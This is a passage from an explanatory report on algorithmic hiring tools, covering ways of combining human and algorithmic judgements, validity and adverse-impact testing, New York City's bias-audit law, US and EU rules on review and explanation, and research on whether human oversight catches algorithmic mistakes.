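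Employers also do not see how rejected applicants would have performed, so even a patient manager learns only about the applicants the tool wrongly recommended. Seeing several of these recruits fail can make the manager more careful about whom the tool favours, but there is no similar evidence about the people it rejects.

An employer could give managers faster feedback by having them practise on old files. They would read the application of someone who joined years ago, see the tool's score and the reasons for it, predict how well the person did, and then see how they actually did. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on 12 applications in much the same way, with maths scores as the right answers. Personnel files, however, would cover only people the employer had hired. Their performance ratings could also be unfair, and managers might then learn to repeat an earlier supervisor's prejudices.

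### Combining independent judgements

Employers could also stop asking managers to judge the algorithm's advice at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a study by a largely different team, tested a procedure that they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the algorithm's answer, and the algorithm judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision.
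3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the algorithm's answer, and this settles it.

The procedure amounts to a majority vote that skips the third voter when the first two agree. If each person is right a share h of the time, the algorithm is right a share a of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

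The first term covers cases in which the first person and the algorithm are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with whichever is right. With 1,000 applicants, managers who are right 70 per cent of the time and an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time, the three terms give 560, 98 and 168 correct decisions. The total is 82.6 per cent, which is better than either the managers or the algorithm alone. The second manager has to read the 380 applications on which the first manager and the algorithm disagree.

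The result depends heavily on how often the managers are right. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, accuracy would be 74.4 per cent, and the employer would do better to use the algorithm alone. With this algorithm, the procedure improves accuracy only if managers are right more than two-thirds of the time.

Berger and colleagues took existing experiments in which some decisions had been made without AI, and calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the algorithm. They did not ask anyone to follow the procedure. Across ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, fake news and predictions of rearrest, the calculated decisions were on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than those of people given the AI's advice in the usual way.

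Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 experimental conditions. The procedure was more accurate than people with explanations in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three conditions in which it was less accurate all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance. Eight of the 16 conditions came from Bansal and colleagues' work on beer and book reviews, where people had both explanations and immediate feedback. The procedure was not less accurate in any of those eight.

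The count of 11 out of 16 slightly overstates the evidence. The 16 conditions reuse the same few tasks, and in three of the hotel-review conditions people saw an explanation without the algorithm's answer, which is not explained advice in the usual sense.

The procedure improves accuracy because people seldom change their minds. In the ten datasets, when the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a tie-breaker who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. But fewer of the algorithm's mistakes are corrected under this procedure,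 which is a drawback for an employer who wants managers mainly to catch them.

None of the datasets concerned hiring, but Dell'Acqua's figures allow a rough estimate for it. His recruiters were right 72 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with advice from the algorithm that was right 85 per cent of the time. The formula gives about 86 per cent for the same recruiters and algorithm, with a second recruiter needed for about a third of the applications. The true figure would probably be lower, because the algorithm made its mistakes on close calls, which recruiters are also likely to get wrong.

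The extra reading limits where employers can use the procedure. Berger and colleagues found that between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a tie-breaker, and they suggest saving the most skilled people for this. The first person still has to judge every case without help, which is impractical when 2,400 people apply for one position. It is more realistic for a shortlist of 30, if managers have not already seen the scores.

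## How employers test whether a screening rule works

The calculations so far have mostly taken the algorithm's accuracy as given, but an employer has to measure it. Reading the rule isn't enough, because how sensible a rule looks is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts.

Basing half of the score on a work sample, as the worked rule does, seems reasonable, but the marks may have little to do with sales if the job is selling by telephone and the sample is a written exercise. A rule that gave points for a short commute would look odd but might predict quite well who stays in the job. The formula in Dargnies and colleagues' experiment deducted points from men and still picked the better worker more often than the managers did. At the Fortune 500 firm in Li and colleagues' study, screeners read each CV and could presumably have given reasons for their choices. Yet among interviewees,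 those whom screeners were most likely to favour were no more likely to be hired than the others, and perhaps slightly less likely.

### A validity study, step by step

A validity study checks whether people with higher scores later do better at the job. Suppose an employer scores 1,000 applicants with the example rule and hires 100 of them.

The employer first has to define job performance. Supervisor ratings are easy to collect, but Fabris and colleagues note that minority employees may receive lower ratings where a good personal relationship with the manager helps an employee's rating. Length of service is more objective but is also biased, because a reliable commute can affect job satisfaction, and discrimination has shaped where people live and which areas have good public transport. An employer who defines performance as staying for two years may therefore find that the commute rule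 predicts well, partly because it favours applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

Next, the employer records each applicant's score and hides it from the supervisors who will rate the new recruits. A supervisor who knows a recruit scored 95 may rate them more generously, which would make the rule look better than it is. The vendor also has to leave the rule unchanged, or say when it changes, so that the study does not mix scores from two versions of the rule.

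Some employers save time by testing a screening rule on their current staff instead of waiting for new recruits. This works only if the study compares stronger employees with weaker ones. A model trained to distinguish current employees from random people, as pymetrics' models are, could do so perfectly and still give the best and worst employees the same score.

After a year, the employer collects the ratings and computes the correlation between scores and ratings. An analyst multiplies each recruit's distance from the average score by their distance from the average rating, adds up the products, and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. If the result is 0.20 with 100 recruits, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.38, so the rule could be worthless or fairly good. With 400 recruits and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.29.

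The last step is to correct for having seen only the people who were hired. Most of them had high scores, so they differ less from one another than the applicants did, and this usually weakens the correlation. If u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the recruits' scores, the usual correction is

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

If the standard deviation is 12 points among applicants and 8 among recruits, u is 1.5 and the corrected validity is 0.29. The correction does not make the study more precise, and the interval now runs from about 0.01 to 0.52. The correction also assumes that the employer selected applicants on the score itself and that the relationship between score and performance is the same at low scores, where nobody was hired.

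A bad estimate of the spread in applicants' scores can inflate the corrected validity. If the analyst had not kept the rejected applicants' scores and used a standard deviation of 16 from a more varied group, the corrected validity would be 0.38. Sackett and colleagues criticised similar overcorrection in earlier research on selection methods.

With a validity of 0.29, about 59 of every 100 applicants with above-average scores would also perform above average, compared with 50 if scores were unrelated to performance. This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

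### Testing a rule when rejected applicants' outcomes are missing

The correction estimates what the employer would have seen with a full range of scores, but it cannot show how a different rule would have performed. Li and colleagues faced this problem because their algorithms would have chosen many people the firm had never interviewed.

One study compared two algorithms with a firm's screeners. A conventional algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it chose the one whose prediction was less certain. It could then use that applicant's outcome to update its predictions.

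The first test included only people who had been interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This comparison uses real outcomes but leaves out everyone the screeners turned away.

To include the others, they gave more weight to interviewed applicants whose CVs resembled those of people the firm rarely interviewed. In an invented example, an algorithm picks 100 applicants with conventional CVs and 100 with unusual ones. The firm interviewed 50 of the conventional applicants and hired 10, and interviewed 10 of the unusual ones and hired 4. A simple count gives 14 hires from 60 interviews, or 23 per cent. But each conventional interviewee represents two applicants and each unusual one represents ten, so the weighted estimate is 60 hires from 200 applicants, or 30 per cent.

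This estimate would be too high if screeners chose the few unusual applicants they interviewed for promising qualities that the researchers could not see. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because the screeners had largely the same CV information as the researchers and did not meet the applicants. They also tested this using the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient screeners. If screeners could spot such qualities, applicants who got past a strict screener should have done better at interview than those who got past a lenient one, but they did not.

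Random assignment also made it possible to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they were assigned a lenient screener. Those the exploring algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired, so following its advice in borderline cases would have helped.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
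| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

An employer who measured only the share hired would choose the conventional algorithm and might not notice that it had cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half.

Being hired doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a few recruits. Among these recruits, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to later ratings and promotions than the scores of a model that imitated the screeners. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

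### An adverse-impact check

Checking for adverse impact takes less time because it needs no performance data. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the rule passes 50 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.36, so

impact ratio = 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

This is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.80. If 40 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

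Chance can produce a low ratio when few people apply, so analysts also test whether the difference is statistically significant. Overall, 86 of the 200 applicants passed, a rate of 0.43. The test divides the gap between the groups by the variation expected from chance:

z = (0.50 − 0.36) / √(0.43 × 0.57 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.00

The usual threshold is 1.96, so this result is barely significant. If 25 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women had passed, the impact ratio would still be 0.72, but z would be only 1.41. The employer would then need more applicants before drawing a conclusion.

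A low ratio gives the employer a reason to check whether the rule measures something the job needs and whether another rule would predict as well with a smaller gap, but it does not prove that the rule is unlawful. A rule can also have a high ratio and still be useless, since choosing applicants by lottery would produce a ratio close to 1 and a validity of zero.

### What 4.2 million applications revealed

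Combining applications for different jobs can hide adverse impact. Across all the pymetrics applications that Bommasani and colleagues studied, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8, as the vendor's own researchers had found earlier. Bommasani and colleagues object that American guidance applies to each job separately. If an algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women could look equal.

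They therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. With hundreds of positions, some would appear to show adverse impact by chance, so they adjusted the significance test to limit false alarms. The adjustment reduced the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6 per cent to the one in ten mentioned earlier. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and matching the most successful group's rate there would have sent another 29,320 applications forward.

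Even grouping similar jobs hid failures in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 17 per cent of the positions failed the test.

These disparities arose even though the games contained no explicit demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. An employer therefore has to check the results for its own applicants as well as rely on tests during development. The true number of affected applications is probably higher, because about 62 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups in the analysis.

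Bommasani and colleagues could also see outcomes across employers, which no single employer can. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none of them, more than if the ten decisions had been independent. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by any other employer using that model. In an earlier study, Kline and colleagues sent made-up applications to 108 large American companies that did not all use one vendor. Rejections by every company were about as common as chance would predict.

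To test whether the repeatedly rejected people were unsuited to the jobs they had chosen, the researchers asked the vendor, pymetrics, to run 1,000 randomly selected applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants for whom pymetrics could produce results. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to jobs connected with those they had actually applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

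The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or the models' validity, so they cannot tell whether the models with low impact ratios were good predictors, or whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs badly.

### What each test needs from the vendor

Most of these tests do not require anyone to look inside the rule.

| Test | What the employer needs | Must anyone see the rule's internals? |
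|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Criteria, weights and cut-off | Yes |
| Validity study | All applicants' original scores, recruits' later performance, and notice of changes to the rule | No |
| Adverse-impact check | Numbers who applied and passed, by group and job | No |
| Rerunning applications | Permission to submit old or edited applications to the same version | No |
| Search for a fairer rule | Alternative versions and how well each predicts | Usually |

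An employer can therefore test a neural network as thoroughly as the worked rule if the vendor hands over the scores. But if a test reveals a problem, someone with access to the model has to find the cause. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same employers equally well, because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

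*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) examined vendors' claims and practices. Few vendors have let outsiders study their screening algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues describe pymetrics as an exception because it has published research and given its data to outsiders, whose findings it could not veto. Most other research on algorithmic hiring relies on data from public job sites, which does not include the screening algorithms' recommendations.

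Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023) describes non-binding advice from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under that advice, employers were responsible for adverse impact caused by a tool they bought, and could not rely on the vendor's own studies of it.

### New York City's bias-audit law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer who uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

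The law doesn't require a validity study or a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply while using a tool that predicts nothing or has an impact ratio of 0.5. The law relies on publicity to make employers choose fairer tools and to help applicants decide where to apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit results about five months after enforcement of the law began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers could buy the same tool, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need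 an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a required audit is missing or no audit was required.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all reported ratios were above 0.8, but an employer with a poor result has a reason not to publish it. They calculate that the maximum fine for violating the law every day for a year is $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

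*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024. The audits covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers found several reasons why a reassuring audit might be wrong.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose that, among applicants who stated their sex, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If 15 of 50 women and 25 of 50 men in this group passed, the ratio for all applicants would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often conceal a ratio below four-fifths in this way.

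For tools that produce scores, the law's test is based on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In an invented example with 100 men and 100 women, 52 men and 48 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92, close to parity. But the employer invites only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, so the ratio for invitations is 0.43.

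Some auditors also combined data in ways that the reports did not make clear. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's worked example appears to merge applications from different positions and employers, the practice that hid the pymetrics disparities. Other auditors used "test data" instead of records of the tool's past use.

### A state review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

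The department relied mainly on complaints, which often did not reach it. The city's helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. To complain, an applicant would also need to know that an algorithm had screened the application, which is hard if the employer has posted no notice.

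Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those calling for better audit reviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints or to investigate all the possible violations the state had identified.

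### Whether managers can use the results

A sound audit helps a manager only if the manager can interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues' team of six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting their results. The results appeared in different formats, and new reports sometimes replaced the previous year's at the same web address. They also quote early news coverage saying the law made companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". An impact ratio cannot prove that, and a manager who believed it could might stop checking the tool's recommendations.

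The HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment understood a dashboard less well after seeing three short ranking criteria. Some of them would probably also struggle with a table of impact ratios or a validity coefficient, although the experiment did not test this. An employer could present the same results as counts of people, such as 59 good performers in every 100 high scorers, or 36 women passing for every 50 men. Someone should still check that managers draw the right conclusions from these counts.

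### Federal rules on testing in the United States

For decades, American employers had a legal reason to run both tests. Federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that an employer whose selection procedure has adverse impact must show through a formal validation study that the procedure is related to the job.

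The federal government is now dismantling this system. The EEOC has stopped enforcing claims based only on unequal results, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The department also objected to the burden of validation studies, for which the Guidelines list 19 to 34 essential documentation requirements, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

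The opinion would treat common procedures such as aptitude tests as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, so a procedure could pass because it looked plausible, even if nobody had measured whether it predicted performance. The opinion is not binding law, and a group of former agency leaders disputes it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises their argument that the Supreme Court has long treated these claims as compatible with the Constitution.

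On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the EEOC's version of the Guidelines, probably including those on adverse impact and validation. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the agency expected to publish the rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. Until then, the EEOC's version remains in place for private employers. The Labor Department has already removed its own version, and the federal personnel office has deleted references to the Guidelines from its civil service rules.

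Private plaintiffs can still sue employers over adverse impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can change. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) makes the same point about the EEOC's decision in late October to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records.

Changes to record-keeping could have a more lasting effect on testing. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. It also separately plans to propose ending the Guidelines' requirement to keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Some state and local requirements would remain. But an employer that stopped collecting this information could no longer calculate an impact ratio, however much the vendor disclosed about the rule.

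## How a single recommendation is overridden, reviewed or appealed

Validity studies and audits examine patterns across many applicants, but an applicant whom the rule wrongly rejects needs someone to correct that one result. In the worked example, the rule rejected applicant A with 66 points because the application form left out A's part-time posts. With the correct experience mark of 60 instead of 40, A would have reached the cut-off of 70.

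The manager might notice the mistake, a second reviewer might catch it, or A might ask for an explanation and a review.

### The manager's override

The manager needs to see A's mark on each criterion and the CV it was based on, because the 40 for experience looks wrong only when compared with A's career. The manager also needs authority to change the result. Correcting the experience mark is better here than overriding the recommendation, because the rule then recommends A on the same terms as everyone else. An override makes sense when the marks are right but the manager knows something relevant that the rule leaves out.

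The recorded reason should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "three part-time posts missing from the form, experience changed from 40 to 60" rather than "strong candidate". Specific reasons also help other applicants, because if several managers mention missing part-time posts, the employer can correct the form and recalculate everyone's marks. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail*, a trade-press opinion article, recommends that employers be able to reconstruct what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgement came in. It offers no data on whether such records improve decisions.

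Asking managers for a reason only when they override a recommendation could discourage overrides. If following the recommendation takes one click and overriding it means writing a paragraph, a busy manager may let a candidate's rejection stand despite doubts about it. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions.

This step fails if nobody opens A's file, which is likely in high-volume hiring. The employer could have someone read the files of applicants just below the cut-off, which would include A's. Managers can also use their authority badly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendations ended up with recruits who left sooner.

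The EU's AI Act will require vendors and employers to make overrides possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the danger of over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (here, employers) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Those logs would not include a reason that a manager types into an email, and neither article sets how many mistakes an overseer must be able to catch.

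These duties will not apply to hiring until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for a group of high-risk uses that includes employment, according to National Law Review. Even then, the Act will cover a private employer's existing system only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. An employer who buys a screening tool in 2026 and keeps the same design could therefore use it for years without either duty applying.

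### Ability to spot mistakes and readiness to object

A manager who lets A's rejection stand may have missed the mistake, or may have had doubts and decided not to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker use signal detection theory to separate these two problems in human oversight. The theory starts from two rates: how often a reviewer objects to wrong outputs (hits) and how often the same reviewer objects to right ones (false alarms). It then calculates

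ability to tell wrong from right: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

reluctance to object: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A reviewer who objects to the same percentage of right outputs as wrong ones has a d′ of zero, however many objections they make.

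Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong, and every objection reverses the recommendation.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 772 |
| Quick to object | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 568 |
| Better informed | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 882 |

The reviewer who is quick to object catches 68 more mistakes than the cautious one but also reverses 272 more good recommendations. The two are equally able to tell good recommendations from bad ones and differ only in how readily they object. The better-informed reviewer is as reluctant to object as the cautious one but better at telling which recommendations are wrong. Only this reviewer makes more correct decisions than the algorithm, which makes 800.

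Telling managers to be more sceptical will probably make them more willing to object but no better at finding mistakes. To help them find more mistakes, an employer has to change what they know or can see, for example by showing the relevant part of the CV next to each mark.

Override rates can be a misleading way to judge reviewers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points to European guidance under which decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But if an algorithm is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would override only 5 per cent of its recommendations. A reviewer who overrode 20 per cent to prove their independence would be wrong in at least three-quarters of those overrides.

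### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help A only by seeing something the first one missed. The second reviewer needs the CV as well as the form, because the form leaves out the part-time posts. They should also form an opinion before seeing the score or the manager's decision, so that they don't simply repeat the first judgement.

The employer also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose two people like the cautious reviewer in the table check all 1,000 recommendations independently, and their mistakes are unrelated.

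| Who can reverse a recommendation | Wrong ones reversed | Right ones reversed | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious reviewer | 50% | 16% | 772 |
| Either of two | 75% | 29% | about 715 |
| Only both together | 25% | 3% | about 830 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree to reverse a recommendation gives the most accurate decisions overall, but leaves three-quarters of the algorithm's mistakes in place. Letting either reviewer reverse it alone would give A the best chance, but would also lead to many more bad overrides. A compromise is to let either reviewer ask for a file's marks to be checked against the CV, and to change the result only if the check finds an error. False alarms would then take reading time but not produce bad decisions.

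Many employers would find it natural to ask a senior colleague to approve overrides. This has the same effect as requiring both people to agree to an override, because the senior colleague sees only the cases where the manager has already objected to the recommendation. If the manager lets A's rejection stand, the senior colleague never sees the case.

The AI Act's rule that two people must verify a result will not help A either. According to the European Commission, the rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, not hiring.

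### What A can demand under data-protection law

If nobody at the employer notices the mistake, A has to take the next step. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

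Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer who relies on the contract or consent exception must let A ask for a person to intervene, give A's side of the case and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22 covers A if the software sent the rejection and nobody looked at the file, but not if the manager read the CV, considered it properly and agreed with the recommendation.

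It is harder to say whether a decision is automated when a manager sees the 66 and clicks "reject". In guidance that Green quotes, European data-protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that an automated credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's score for job applicants, but the case concerned credit.

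Applicant A has a stronger right to human review if nobody read the application than if a manager read it but overlooked the part-time posts.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. She could not tell from this why the phone company had refused her.

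The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the agency used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The agency also can't refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. The Court added that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

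A counterfactual explanation might help A find the mistake or might hide it. If the employer said, "You would have been invited with an experience mark of 60", A could ask how the employer had counted experience. But the employer could just as truthfully say that A needed 88 on the work sample, which would give A no reason to look at experience.

A should therefore also ask for the data. The Court treats the right to check whether personal data are correct as a separate part of the right of access. A list showing "experience: 40" and the posts that the form counted would reveal the mistake, even without an explanation of the rule.

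A post hoc explanation may not meet the requirement to explain what the company "actually applied." In the earlier example, a tool attributed rejections to low experience when employment gaps had caused them. That explanation is concise and easy to understand, but it does not describe the principle actually applied. A would struggle to prove this without access to the rule or other applicants' results.

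The Austrian court's expert had proposed giving the customer a list of other people's scores so that she could check hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exempt trade secrets from this review. A vendor that refuses to explain a score because its method is confidential may therefore have to explain it to a judge, but few applicants are likely to go to court over one rejection.

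### When a manager made the final decision

Article 86 of the AI Act addresses the gap that Article 22 leaves when a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* says that the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A could use this right even if the manager had read the file before following the recommendation. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not entitle A to a new decision.

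It is unclear whether A could rely on Article 86 in December 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the provisions with a later date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

A person also has to know that an algorithm was involved. The European Commission's text of Article 26 will require employers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. That duty is also postponed until December 2027.

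Unlike Article 86, the EU's Platform Work Directive sets a deadline for reviews and requires a remedy. It covers people who work through platforms such as delivery apps, so it wouldn't help A, who applied for an ordinary job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform must give written reasons when it suspends or closes a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

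Some American rules require employers to give notice or keep records but do not entitle applicants to a review. New York City's law makes employers explain how applicants can request an alternative selection process, but does not oblige them to offer one. Illinois has required notice of the use of AI in hiring since January 2026. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Those records could help A in a discrimination case, but A cannot use either state's rule to make a manager reconsider the rejection.

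Under any of these rules, a review may come too late. An employer normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR, and by then B may have started the job. If the review succeeded, A would then get an apology or a place in the next round, but not the job. Employers could avoid this by telling rejected applicants about the review procedure immediately and waiting a few days before making an offer.

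### The case that human oversight does not work

A review is useful only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they depend on people having this ability but cite no evidence for it. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by algorithms. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

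He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. A right to human review after a decision puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

Giving officials discretion may not help either, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

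"Meaningful" oversight usually means that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers already have this authority and use it badly. He also cites studies in which people kept relying too heavily on automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them. He concludes, partly from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, that explanations and transparency meant to help reviewers understand the algorithm seem to make oversight worse.

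That last conclusion is too general, as the apartment experiment in which people made their own estimates first and the later maze experiments both showed. Green's broader point is stronger, because policymakers who require human oversight should have evidence that the overseers can find mistakes.

His second objection is that oversight can make a bad system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes. In A's case, the vendor designed a form that ignores part-time work and the employer bought it without noticing. But the record shows that a manager approved the rejection, so the manager is the easiest person to hold responsible, despite playing no part in designing the form or choosing the tool.

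### Child-welfare workers who corrected wrong scores

The clearest evidence for human review comes from a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decided which reports to investigate with the help of an algorithm that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The algorithm marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

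For some time, the system miscalculated some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

The workers did not ignore the algorithm. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices afterwards followed the risk scores more closely. They didn't follow it blindly either:

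- Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the system had marked by mistake.
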